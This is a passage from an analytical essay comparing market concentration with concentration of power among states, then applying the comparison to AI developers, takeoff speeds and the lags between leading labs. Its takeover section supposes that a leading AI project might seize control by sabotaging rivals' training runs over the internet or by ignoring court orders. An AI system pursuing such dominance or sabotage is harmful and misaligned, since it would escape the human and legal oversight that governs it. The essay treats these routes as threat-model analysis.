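The effects of local identity and norms are the hardest to judge. Europeans seldom slaughtered defeated European armies, which made it easier for losers to recover. Hui thinks shared norms may explain this, but so may the need to keep defeated states as future allies. She rejects the idea that China unified because its people already shared a culture, since Europeans had Christianity in common and stayed divided.

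The table rates the evidence on distance as mixed because geography looks important in a comparison of China and Europe, but Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their eight older systems.

| Condition | Direction in which it pushes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative capacity | Toward one power if one state is well ahead; toward several if all are weak or evenly matched | Well supported: Qin, Europe's failed conquerors and the eight older systems |
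| Cumulativity | Toward one power when conquests quickly yield soldiers and taxes | Well supported: Qin, Rome and formal models |
| Loss-of-strength gradient | Toward several powers when strength falls steeply with distance | Mixed: strong in simulations of Eurasia, inconsistent across the eight older systems |
| Arrival of new powers from outside | Toward several if they come from different sides; toward one if a severe threat comes from a single side | One or two cases for each direction: Europe, and China after 220 BC |
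| Speed of emulation | Toward several if rivals copy the leader in time, but it can also help a latecomer overtake them all | One or two cases: Prussia after 1806, and Qin |
| Ease of dividing opponents | Toward one power | Fairly well supported as a help: Qin and Rome did it and won, but Napoleon did it and lost |
| Local identity and norms | Toward several powers when people resist foreign rule or norms protect the defeated | One or two cases: Spain under Napoleon, and European limits on killing defeated troops |

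## When do markets end in monopoly, and when do several firms survive?

Waltz modelled his theory on economics, but economists do not expect every market to keep many competitors. Some markets support hundreds of firms, some support only three or four no matter how large the market grows, and a few end with a single seller. The cost of competing explains part of the difference.

### How many firms a market can support

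*Sunk costs* are the costs of things such as a plant or a product design, which a firm must pay for before it sells anything and mostly cannot recover if it leaves the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton used these costs to work out the lowest level of concentration a market can have. His *Market Structure* (2007) reviews the later research on why some industries are much more concentrated than others.

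The simplest case is a market where every firm pays the same fixed cost, *F*, to enter. Suppose that customers will spend a total of *S* on the product, and that *N* identical firms each decide how much to make. Each firm gets one *N*th of the sales. Its profit margin is also one *N*th of the price, because competition squeezes margins as firms arrive. It therefore earns *S ÷ N²*, and firms keep entering until this only just covers the cost of entry:

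*N = √(S ÷ F)*

A market four times as large holds twice as many firms. If the market grows without limit, the number of firms can too, and the largest firm's share can shrink towards zero.

The second case is a market where firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising. Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality for their money. Let *β* be the percentage by which a firm's fixed spending rises when it raises quality by 1%. Once the market is large enough for firms to compete in this way, the number it can hold comes from

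*(N − 1)² ÷ N = β ÷ 2*

This formula does not include market size. A larger market makes a better product more profitable, so existing firms spend more, and a newcomer has to match their spending. The table compares the two cases when basic entry costs $10 million and *β* is 4.5.

| Total sales | Firms if the entry cost is fixed | Firms if they compete on quality | Spending by each firm competing on quality |
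|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 4 | 4 | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 10 | 4 | $62.5 million |
| $16 billion | 40 | 4 | $1 billion |

The market would have only three firms if quality were cheaper to improve (*β* of about 2.7), and five if it were more expensive (*β* of 6.4).

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger national markets could be much less concentrated where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but even the largest markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily. Later tests on other industries mostly support this distinction.

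These formulas give the largest number of firms a market can hold, and it may hold fewer. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that two firms can merge without breaching Sutton's limit, although new entrants may later undo the merger's effect. The limit also depends on how fiercely firms cut prices. If two firms sold identical products and undercut each other until the price only covered the cost of making one more unit, neither could recover its entry cost, so a second firm that foresaw this would stay out. A price war may therefore be a sign that a market has more firms than it can keep.

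Competition on quality concentrates a market only if a better product can win customers across most of it. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton described the makers of flowmeters, which measure how fast liquids and gases move through pipes. These firms spend heavily on research, but different uses need different types of meter. Research on one type does little to improve the others, so many specialised firms survive.

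### Do leaders pull away?

A market that can support four firms may have four of equal size, or one large firm and three small ones. The outcome depends on whether the leader or its rivals have more to gain from the next improvement.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist often has more to lose from a rival's patent than the rival has to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and somebody will certainly patent a substitute for its product next year. If the monopolist gets the patent, it goes on earning 100. If a rival gets it, they compete and earn 40 each. The monopolist stands to lose 60 and the rival to gain only 40, so the monopolist will outspend the rival to get the patent, and it may then leave the invention unused. The argument works whenever two competitors together earn less than one monopolist,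 which is usually true.

Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). She assumed that nobody knows when the discovery will come, and that spending more makes an early discovery more likely but not certain. Suppose the invention will make the old product worthless and earn 120 a year for whoever finds it. The monopolist already earns 100 a year, so the invention would raise its income by only 20. The challenger earns nothing yet, so it would gain the full 120. It therefore spends more, and will more likely than not replace the monopolist. This is a version of what economists call the *replacement effect*. As Gilbert explains, Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm would, because the new profits replace ones it already had.

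The two results fit different inventions. A leader has most reason to pre-empt when an invention would give a rival a share of its market, and least reason to hurry when the invention would replace the whole market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, observed that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that patents cannot be sold. If firms can sell them, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, but the monopoly may still survive because the monopolist may be the highest bidder for the patent afterwards. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, shows that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can join the race and the leader can commit itself to a research budget first. The leader then has no reason to wait, because others would take its place and make the discovery anyway.

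The value of a head start depends on whether a follower can overtake the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled two firms whose chance of success grows with their accumulated research experience. The prize is large enough to pay for one research programme, but not for two that both run to the end. If the follower can never have more experience than the leader, even a tiny head start keeps the follower from starting. It can foresee that the leader will eventually have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever the follower does, and that the follower would then have to give up.

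Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model in two ways that can keep the follower in the race. In one version, research has two stages, and a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader. In the other, each firm learns about its rival's effort only after a delay, so a follower can speed up before the leader reacts. As that delay approaches zero, the tiny head start becomes decisive again. Secrecy can thus keep a race open, because a leader that sees everything its rivals do can always put in slightly more effort.

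Evidence from real industries often shows that firms that are behind try harder to innovate than firms defending a lead. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies from 1995, 1997 and 2004 that found this. The extra effort helps to keep several competitors in a market, as emulation helps to keep several rival powers among states, though a follower that tries harder may still fail.

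Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers asked in 1993 whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink over a long contest. Their main finding was that the contest tends to move towards whichever position gives the two firms the larger joint profit. Suppose two firms earn 40 each when they are level, but when one leads, the leader earns 90 and the laggard 10. The leader has 50 to lose if the gap closes and the laggard has 30 to gain, so the leader tries harder and the gap persists. If the leader earned only 60, it would have 20 to lose, and the laggard would try harder. The gap is therefore most likely to last where a dominant firm can charge much higher prices than two equals could. Budd, Harris and Vickers also found several weaker effects, some of which push the other way.

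### Experience and lock-in

Selling more can make a firm stronger, much as conquest strengthens a state when cumulativity is high. In many factories, the cost of a unit falls by a fairly steady percentage each time total past output doubles. Suppose it falls by 20%. A firm that has made 8,000 units has doubled its output three more times than a firm that has made 1,000, so its unit costs are about half as high. If each firm then makes another 56,000 units, the leader is still 7,000 ahead, but its unit costs are only about 4% lower. Learning from production therefore gives the leader a large advantage, but the advantage fades if the laggard survives long enough.

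In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modeled two firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. The leader may cut its price to win the next sale, because the sale will lower its own costs and deny experience to its rival. Under fairly broad conditions, the leader becomes more likely to win each sale, until both firms have learned nearly all they can.

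In 2010, David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and two colleagues modeled forgetting as well as learning. Firms lose know-how when staff leave or production stops. In the model, this could make dominance more lasting, though one might expect it to cancel the effect of learning. A laggard that sells little forgets what it knew, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its rival's sales low. The long-run results ranged from a modest lead to complete dominance, and the same costs and demand could sometimes lead to either.

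Customers can also strengthen a leader. Brian Arthur (1989) described buyers who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Suppose half of them value A at 10 points more than B, the other half have the opposite preference, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite, and the lead changes by chance. Once either technology is more than 10 buyers ahead, even people who initially preferred the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. Chance will eventually produce such a lead, and the winner may be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

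This result occurs only if the benefit from earlier buyers outweighs people's preferences. If that benefit stopped growing at 6 points, neither group would ever switch, and both technologies would survive. Lock-in to a technology also does not necessarily give one firm a monopoly. VHS drove Betamax out of the market for home video recorders, but many companies made VHS machines.

### Why firms seldom merge into one

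If a monopoly would earn more than competing firms earn in total, those firms should be able to merge and share the gain. However, *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that some mergers reduce the joint profits of the firms that take part. *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) analyzes identical firms that each decide how much to sell. With convenient numbers for cost and demand, each of *n* firms earns 144 ÷ (*n* + 1)², so one firm alone earns 36, two earn 16 each, and three earn 9 each.

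If two of the three merge, their joint profit falls from 18 to 16. The merged firm produces less in order to raise the price, but its rival responds by producing more. The rival's profit rises from 9 to 16, although it has done nothing. In general, a merger of *M* firms out of *N* pays only if

*(N + 1)² > M × (N − M + 2)²*

With ten firms, nine would have to join. The required share is lowest, at 80%, when there are five firms.

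A merger of all three firms would raise their total profit from 27 to 36, but each would rather stay out and let the other two merge. If one firm tried to buy the other two, either could refuse and earn 16 as the only remaining rival, so each would ask for at least 16. The buyer would have 4 left, which is less than the 9 it started with. If there were only two firms, the buyer could pay its rival 16 and keep 20. *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) analysed bargaining of this kind and found that firms can buy their way to monopoly only in industries that already have few firms. A firm that holds out is free-riding, like a state that leaves others to resist a hegemon, but here free-riding prevents consolidation instead of helping it.

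These results depend a good deal on their assumptions. The example assumes that the merged firm is no larger than either of the firms that formed it, as if it had closed one of its two factories. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a different pattern of demand under which any group of firms gains by merging. If firms set prices instead of quantities, a merger always benefits the merging firms, though it benefits the other firms more. *Monopolization through acquisitions in a differentiated product industry* finds that when firms with differing products compete on price, acquisitions can produce a monopoly even if there are many firms. *Mergers under entry* finds that some mergers that lose money at first are profitable in the long run.

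Mergers might also cut costs, but Dunaway puts the savings at only 1 to 2% in practice. An advantage in the market matters more. If two firms that merge can set their output first and force the others to adapt, the merger is profitable whenever there are at least four firms. Firms usually hold back from merging because outsiders gain by it. Here the outsiders lose, so they have reason to merge as well, and the process can spread.

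A less extreme outcome is more typical when nothing forbids mergers. *Competing for the Quiet Life* (Legros, Newman and Udvari, 2023) models a large number of identical producers that can each stay independent or combine under professional managers. They usually end up as a few large firms. American history partly supports this. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux found that more than 1,800 firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904, when the law hardly restrained them. Of the 93 merged companies whose market share she could trace, 42 held at least 70% of their market. That is far more consolidation than the 80% result would suggest, though most of the 93 fell short of 70%. Many of the large new companies later lost market share to new competitors.

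### How long leaders last

Whether 20 years at the top is a long time depends on how long chance alone would keep a firm there. Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* (2004; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2007) proposes a benchmark in which the gap between the two largest firms moves up and down at random, and neither firm tends to gain on the other. Even then, leads can last surprisingly long, because random movements often take a long time to close a gap.

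Sutton compared this benchmark with 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the comparison because its leading firms rarely merged. Within 15 years the second-largest firm had overtaken the leader in 11 industries, against about 15 expected by chance, a difference small enough to be luck. But in a separate test on 18 industries where the two firms' shares had crossed once, they crossed again in the later half of the remaining years in only 5, against 9 expected by chance. Leaders seem to have lasted somewhat longer than they would have by chance.

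Kato and Honjo (2009) found in *The persistence of market leadership* that Japanese market leaders kept first place for an average of 20 years from 1975. Leadership lasted longer in industries that needed a lot of capital and in those with legal cartels.

Sutton doubted that any single mechanism explained the pattern. Makers of cash registers moved from electromechanical machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks, and their market shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers kept introducing new varieties too, but rivals copied each success at once and shares barely moved. Brewers quickly matched one another's new bottles and cans in the late 1970s. But when Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, the others were slow to respond and Asahi rose to second place. The top two makers of pocket calculators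 both increased their research and took market share from the others, as Sutton's theory of competition on quality would predict.

The American car and tyre industries both consolidated but stopped well short of monopoly. According to the economist Steven Klepper, the United States had roughly 270 carmakers at the peak in 1909 and about as many tyre makers in 1922. Most then disappeared in what economists call a *shakeout*, although sales kept rising for years. By the late 1930s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than four-fifths of American cars, and four companies dominated tyres.

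Klepper's explanation was that improvements in production are worth more to larger firms. A method that saves a dollar per tyre is worth $5 million a year to a company that makes 5 million tyres a year, but $100,000 to one that makes 100,000. Larger firms therefore do more research and cut their costs faster. Prices fall until newcomers can no longer enter and small firms have to leave. Firms have an advantage if they entered early, and so had longer to grow, or if their founders had experience in related industries.

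Large firms could still overtake one another. Ford made about half of all American cars in the early 1920s, but General Motors had passed it by the early 1930s. Foreign companies later broke into both industries. Toyota and Honda took a large part of the American car market, while Bridgestone of Japan and Michelin of France together bought three of the four leading tyre makers. Like the powers that Dehio saw arriving from the edge of Europe, these companies had grown strong in places where the established leaders could not stop them.

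### The law above the firms

Standard Oil came much closer to monopoly. John D. Rockefeller's company bought most of the refineries in Cleveland in 1872, helped by secret discounts from the railways, and by around 1880 it refined about 90% of American oil. Its market advantage made mergers profitable. Its share had fallen to around two-thirds by 1911, partly because newly discovered oil in Texas allowed companies such as Gulf and Texaco to grow. That year the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies, and it complied.

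Firms compete under governments that can forbid a merger, punish a cartel or break up a winner. States in an anarchic system have no such authority to appeal to, which is the main reason to be careful when using markets as evidence about rival powers. According to Gilbert, American authorities challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003, citing harm to innovation as a reason in 41 cases. A market with four firms may have stayed that way because the firms could not legally take over one another.

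The law also makes some kinds of consolidation easier. A company can sell itself under a contract that courts will enforce, and its shareholders can leave with the money. A state that gives up its army has no such assurance that the terms will be kept, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. Firms also cannot lawfully use force on one another, so size gives them less power over rivals than an army would.

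Markets can also replace lost competitors much more easily than most systems of states can. When a company fails, other firms buy its buildings and machines. Its staff find other jobs, and some may start new competitors. Klepper found that many of Detroit's most successful carmakers had founders who had worked for earlier ones. By contrast, whatever Qin conquered was no longer available to its remaining rivals.

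### The market for AI models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) applies this reasoning to companies that make *foundation models*, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Training a leading model costs a great deal up front, but serving each additional customer costs little. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the market lacks the separate niches that protect makers of flowmeters, at least for the most general systems.

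Spending on computing power for leading models had grown about threefold a year. In Sutton's first formula, the number of firms falls if costs grow faster than sales. If training costs tripled each year while sales doubled, a market with room for ten firms would have room for fewer than four after five years. If both tripled, the number would not change. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, in which it can support only one firm, but they think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

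Under Sutton's second formula, by contrast, AI companies choose these costs, and they spend more because they expect the market to grow and want the best model. Higher spending would then keep the number of firms small but would not by itself reduce it to one. A lasting group of three or four very large companies fits this account better than a monopoly does.

The early history of generative AI shows that a technical lead can disappear quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, both using OpenAI's GPT-4 models, together had 69% of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' preferences. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which suggests that customers switch suppliers more slowly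 than rivals catch up technically. By late 2026, several companies were still competing for the lead, so the market had not tipped to one of them.

Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and Korinek and Vipra compare this to a price war that eliminates profits. They warn that markets for digital platforms such as social networks also began with many entrants and heavy losses, before a shakeout left one or a few winners. One cause of that concentration is much weaker for AI models, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. User data helps improve models, but it is not the main source of better quality, and laggards may even benefit more from it if each extra piece of data adds less than the last.

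A stronger reason to expect a widening gap is that AI can help build better AI. A company with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, and so improve its next model faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let the leader move further ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. The loop resembles learning by doing in factories, where the gains eventually run out and laggards can catch up, but nobody knows whether or when this would happen with AI research.

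Counting companies may also overstate how many independent competitors there are. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in one estimate from early 2024, and it supplied all the leading developers. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google's parent company had both invested in Anthropic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller company, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups, so the resources of struggling firms went to some of the largest companies. But staff can also leave a leading developer to start a rival, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

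In July 2024 the competition authorities of the United States, Britain and the European Union issued a joint statement about the control of chips and other inputs, and about partnerships between large firms and AI developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest further measures, such as requiring leading companies to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, but they acknowledge that spreading powerful technology this way could be dangerous.

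All of these measures require governments to remain stronger than the companies they regulate. Korinek and Vipra expect that control of AI that can do any intellectual work would bring political and social power as well as profit. Standard Oil, despite its size, could not defy a Supreme Court order. An AI company that could safely ignore such an order would itself be a pole, and its competitors would have to resist it without help from the courts.

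## How far ahead would one AI system have to be?

If an AI company could safely ignore the courts, its rivals' chances of stopping it would depend on how far behind they were and whether they were catching up. People usually measure this gap in months. A three-month lead means little when products improve by 10% a year, but it could be decisive if the leader's systems became several times more capable in that time.

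### When does a lead grow?

Let *x* be the capability of an AI project, on a scale where doubling it means twice as much useful work. If the project uses its own systems to build better ones, a simple model of its progress is

*dx/dt = a·x^φ*

The left side is how fast capability rises. The constant *a* stands for everything else the project needs, such as chips and staff, and *φ* (phi) measures how much existing capability helps with the next improvement. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *a·x^(φ − 1)*. When φ is 1, leader and follower grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. When φ is above 1, the leader grows at a higher rate and the ratio grows without limit. When φ is below 1, the follower grows at a higher rate and the ratio falls towards 1.

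The table starts with a leader that is twice as capable as its follower and gives both the same *a*.

| φ | Ratio once the follower has grown fourfold | Ratio once the follower has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 184 |

In the bottom row, the leader's capability becomes infinite by the time the follower has grown about twelvefold. This is impossible, so some limit the equation leaves out, such as energy or chip supply, would have to slow the leader first. Smaller leads take longer to matter. With φ at 1.5, a leader that starts only 10% ahead becomes twice as capable as its follower once the follower has grown fortyfold, and growth may run into limits before then.

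In all three rows, the follower reaches each level the same number of months after the leader, whatever the value of φ. An outsider who finds that one company has stayed three months behind another for years therefore can't tell from that whether the gap in strength is growing or shrinking.

Evidence about φ has to come from research itself. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones used a similar equation, in which new ideas depend on the number of researchers and on what they already know. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That points to strongly diminishing returns when humans do the research. But better AI systems can serve as more and better researchers, so capability enters the equation twice, which can add as much as 1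 to the exponent. Adding the full 1 turns an exponent of −0.5 into 0.5, at which leads shrink, and an exponent of 0.2 into 1.2, at which they grow explosively. A shortage of chips for experiments would make the addition smaller, because extra researchers would have to wait to run theirs.

The two projects may also differ in *a*. If the leader doubles its capability every five months and the follower every six, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's doubles every 30 months, even when φ is 1.

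### How many rivals could a leader outmatch?

When both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, a lead in months converts easily into a ratio of strength. If the lead is *L* and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is stronger by a factor of

*2^(L ÷ D)*

Suppose that several equally strong rivals are all three months behind and unite against the leader, and that their strengths simply add.

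| Doubling time | Leader's strength compared with one rival | Rivals needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 8 | 8 |

The leader outmatches *k* such rivals if *2^(L ÷ D)* is greater than *k*. It needs a lead of more than one doubling time to beat two rivals, two doubling times to beat four, and three to beat eight. Doubling the number of rivals therefore offsets only one more doubling time of lead.

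Rivals have even less combined strength if they trail the leader at different distances. Suppose the second project is one doubling time behind the first, the third is one behind the second, and so on. The rivals then have a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the leader's strength, and their total stays below the leader's however many there are. Together they can match the leader only if they follow one another more closely.

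The assumption that strengths add could overstate or understate what a coalition can do. Allies may hold back, as in the coalition models, or refuse to share their best systems. Many weaker systems may be unable to do what one stronger system can, such as find a flaw in a rival's software that none of them would notice. But defenders may need less strength than attackers, and allies that pool their research can gain more than the sum of their separate capabilities. With φ at 1.5, three rivals with a capability of 1 each would all fall behind a leader with 1.2. If they could work as a single project with a capability of 3, they would grow about 1.6 times as fast as the leader.

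### Arguments about decisive leads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would either run out of improvements quickly or improve very fast. Anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which in the equation means a φ very close to 1. He thought the fast phase might last weeks or even hours and happen inside a single project, so no one would have time to balance against it.

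Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the economy, rather than in one place. He thought most progress comes from many small innovations made by many different people and firms, so a project that relied on its own ideas would have to out-invent everybody else combined. Its discoveries would also leak or be worth selling. In the model, even modest copying shrinks a lead quickly. If two projects grow at the same exponential rate, but the follower also copies enough of the leader's methods to close 10% of the remaining gap each month, a follower that starts at half the leader's level will reach about 85% of it within a year. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the discoveries that matter would be few and easy to keep secret, or many and widely shared.

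Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the time AI might take to rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence with the usual gaps between competing projects. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union, and sent a man into space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. If the rise took a few days, even the shortest of these gaps would leave the leader as the only project with superintelligence. If it took decades, many projects would go through it together. Bostrom thought a rise lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

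Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that one project could win even without a sudden jump. If technology came to advance ten times faster for everyone, a project with an ordinary lead of two years would be twenty years of normal progress ahead, about the distance from the biplanes of the 1920s to the jets of the 1940s. The leader could preserve its advantage by using its discoveries itself instead of selling them.

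This argument works only if the lead stays the same length while everything else accelerates. But AI systems could also speed up spying, reverse engineering and independent rediscovery, which could shrink a two-year lead to a few months as research speeds up. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. The general point about calendar time still holds, because the factor *2^(L ÷ D)* depends on the ratio of the lead to the doubling time. If both shrink by the same proportion, the leader is no stronger relative to its rivals than before.

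Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asked in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) whether a state could come to dominate without attacking anyone. In the past, a country that grew faster eventually slowed down, and others copied its methods. Davidson argued that advanced AI and robots could make an economy grow faster as it gets larger (φ above 1). A leading country might then produce nearly all of the world's output. The system would have consolidated without any attack that clearly called for rivals to form a coalition.

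This result depends heavily on how the rest of the world behaves. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if the other countries could pool their technology and capital, they would start with the larger economy and, in the model, have the advantage. They could also refuse to sell minerals or machinery that the leader needs. But each country would have a reason to trade with the leader while the others held out. Physical limits would eventually slow the leader and let others catch up, unless it had already taken something that only one side can have, such as the best positions for collecting energy in space.

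Close races make a lasting takeover harder for two reasons. First, each cycle of self-improvement takes time. If training a new system takes three to six months, a leader that is three months ahead can complete at most one cycle before its nearest rival reaches the same starting point. Second, the leader has to use its better system to gain control before that happens. Winning elections or buying up an industry takes years, so a leader with only a few months would need a faster method, such as sabotaging its rivals' training runs over the internet.

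If the leader fails to do this in time, the others can see what its further growth would mean and combine against it. Players of strategy games often do this when one of them pulls ahead, although computer-controlled opponents may let a human player keep growing until they win. AI systems that understood the danger might balance more reliably than historical states, whose rulers had poor information and slow communications. They would still need enough combined strength, which they might not have if the doubling time were very short. The argument from training times is also weaker if systems can learn new skills without retraining, or if most improvement comes from the software around a model, which programmers can change within hours.

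An AI system would need a larger lead to dominate states that have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect. They cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. If Fearon is right, an AI developer could be many times more capable than its rivals and still be unable to coerce a nuclear state. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears, even if mistaken, could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

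### How close are the leading developers?

No AI model had an overwhelming lead in the public rankings of late 2026. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests of AI models into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four places on the index went to *closed* models, which customers can use but not download. The next four went to *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the numbers the models learned in training. The best open-weight model was three points behind first place, so the four closed models were within three points of one another. The index measures performance on tests, and a three-point lead does not correspond to any particular advantage in a conflict.

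Two of the leading companies have published a more direct measure of progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with that company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the two curves who is ahead, because each company calculates loss with its own code. They can compare only how steeply the curves fall.

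Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. The difference came largely from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points worse.

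### How quickly do imitators catch up?

Open-weight models give a better idea of how long a public lead lasts. For each major open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November, the model matched a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

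Part of that growth comes from how the lag is measured. The lag rises by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. Averages over longer periods are more informative. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind is open-source AI?* has another series, in which the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen as low as 2.2 months, so imitators have closed most of a large gap before.

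The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in computer security. A larger gap is worrying in this field because a cyberattack is one of the few ways a leader could use a short advantage before it disappeared.

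Mozilla converts one of these lags into a ratio. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). At the same doubling time, lags of three to ten months correspond to ratios of about 1.5 to 3.5. Two to four followers could match such a leader if their strengths added and task length were a fair measure of strength.

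Task length for open models was doubling even faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. One reason to doubt that projection is that Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the larger problem is that it is easier to approach a leader by copying it than to pass it that way.

The same lead is a larger advantage when measured in effective computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the computing power used in leading training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms and better use of finished models had each added a factor of about three. Together, these increased effective computing power more than thirtyfold a year, doubling it about every two and a half months. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.5 for task length.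 Neither number is a ratio of power, and nobody has shown how large either would have to be for one system to overcome a rival.

### Does the leader have more computing power?

The gap in hardware is much larger than the gap in test scores, at least between the United States and China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, had about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

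Figures for whole companies support the comparison of two sites, which could mislead on its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Electricity is not the main obstacle; Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a far smaller gap than in chips.

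If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fourteenfold shortage of computing power should put a developer about 2.4 years behind, but the best Chinese models were only months behind. One explanation is that their developers also used American resources. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology commentator's newsletter, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and training on the outputs of American models. The US government and American companies acted against all three in November 2026, which Parekh thinks could lengthen the American lead from between three and six months to nine months.

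Another explanation is that a leading model may need less computing power than outsiders believed. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If each chip at Horinger ran at about 40% of its rated speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in roughly five weeks. But it could not run as many experiments as Colossus 2, or keep as many finished systems working at once. Two developers with equally good models could therefore have very different numbers of AI systems at work.

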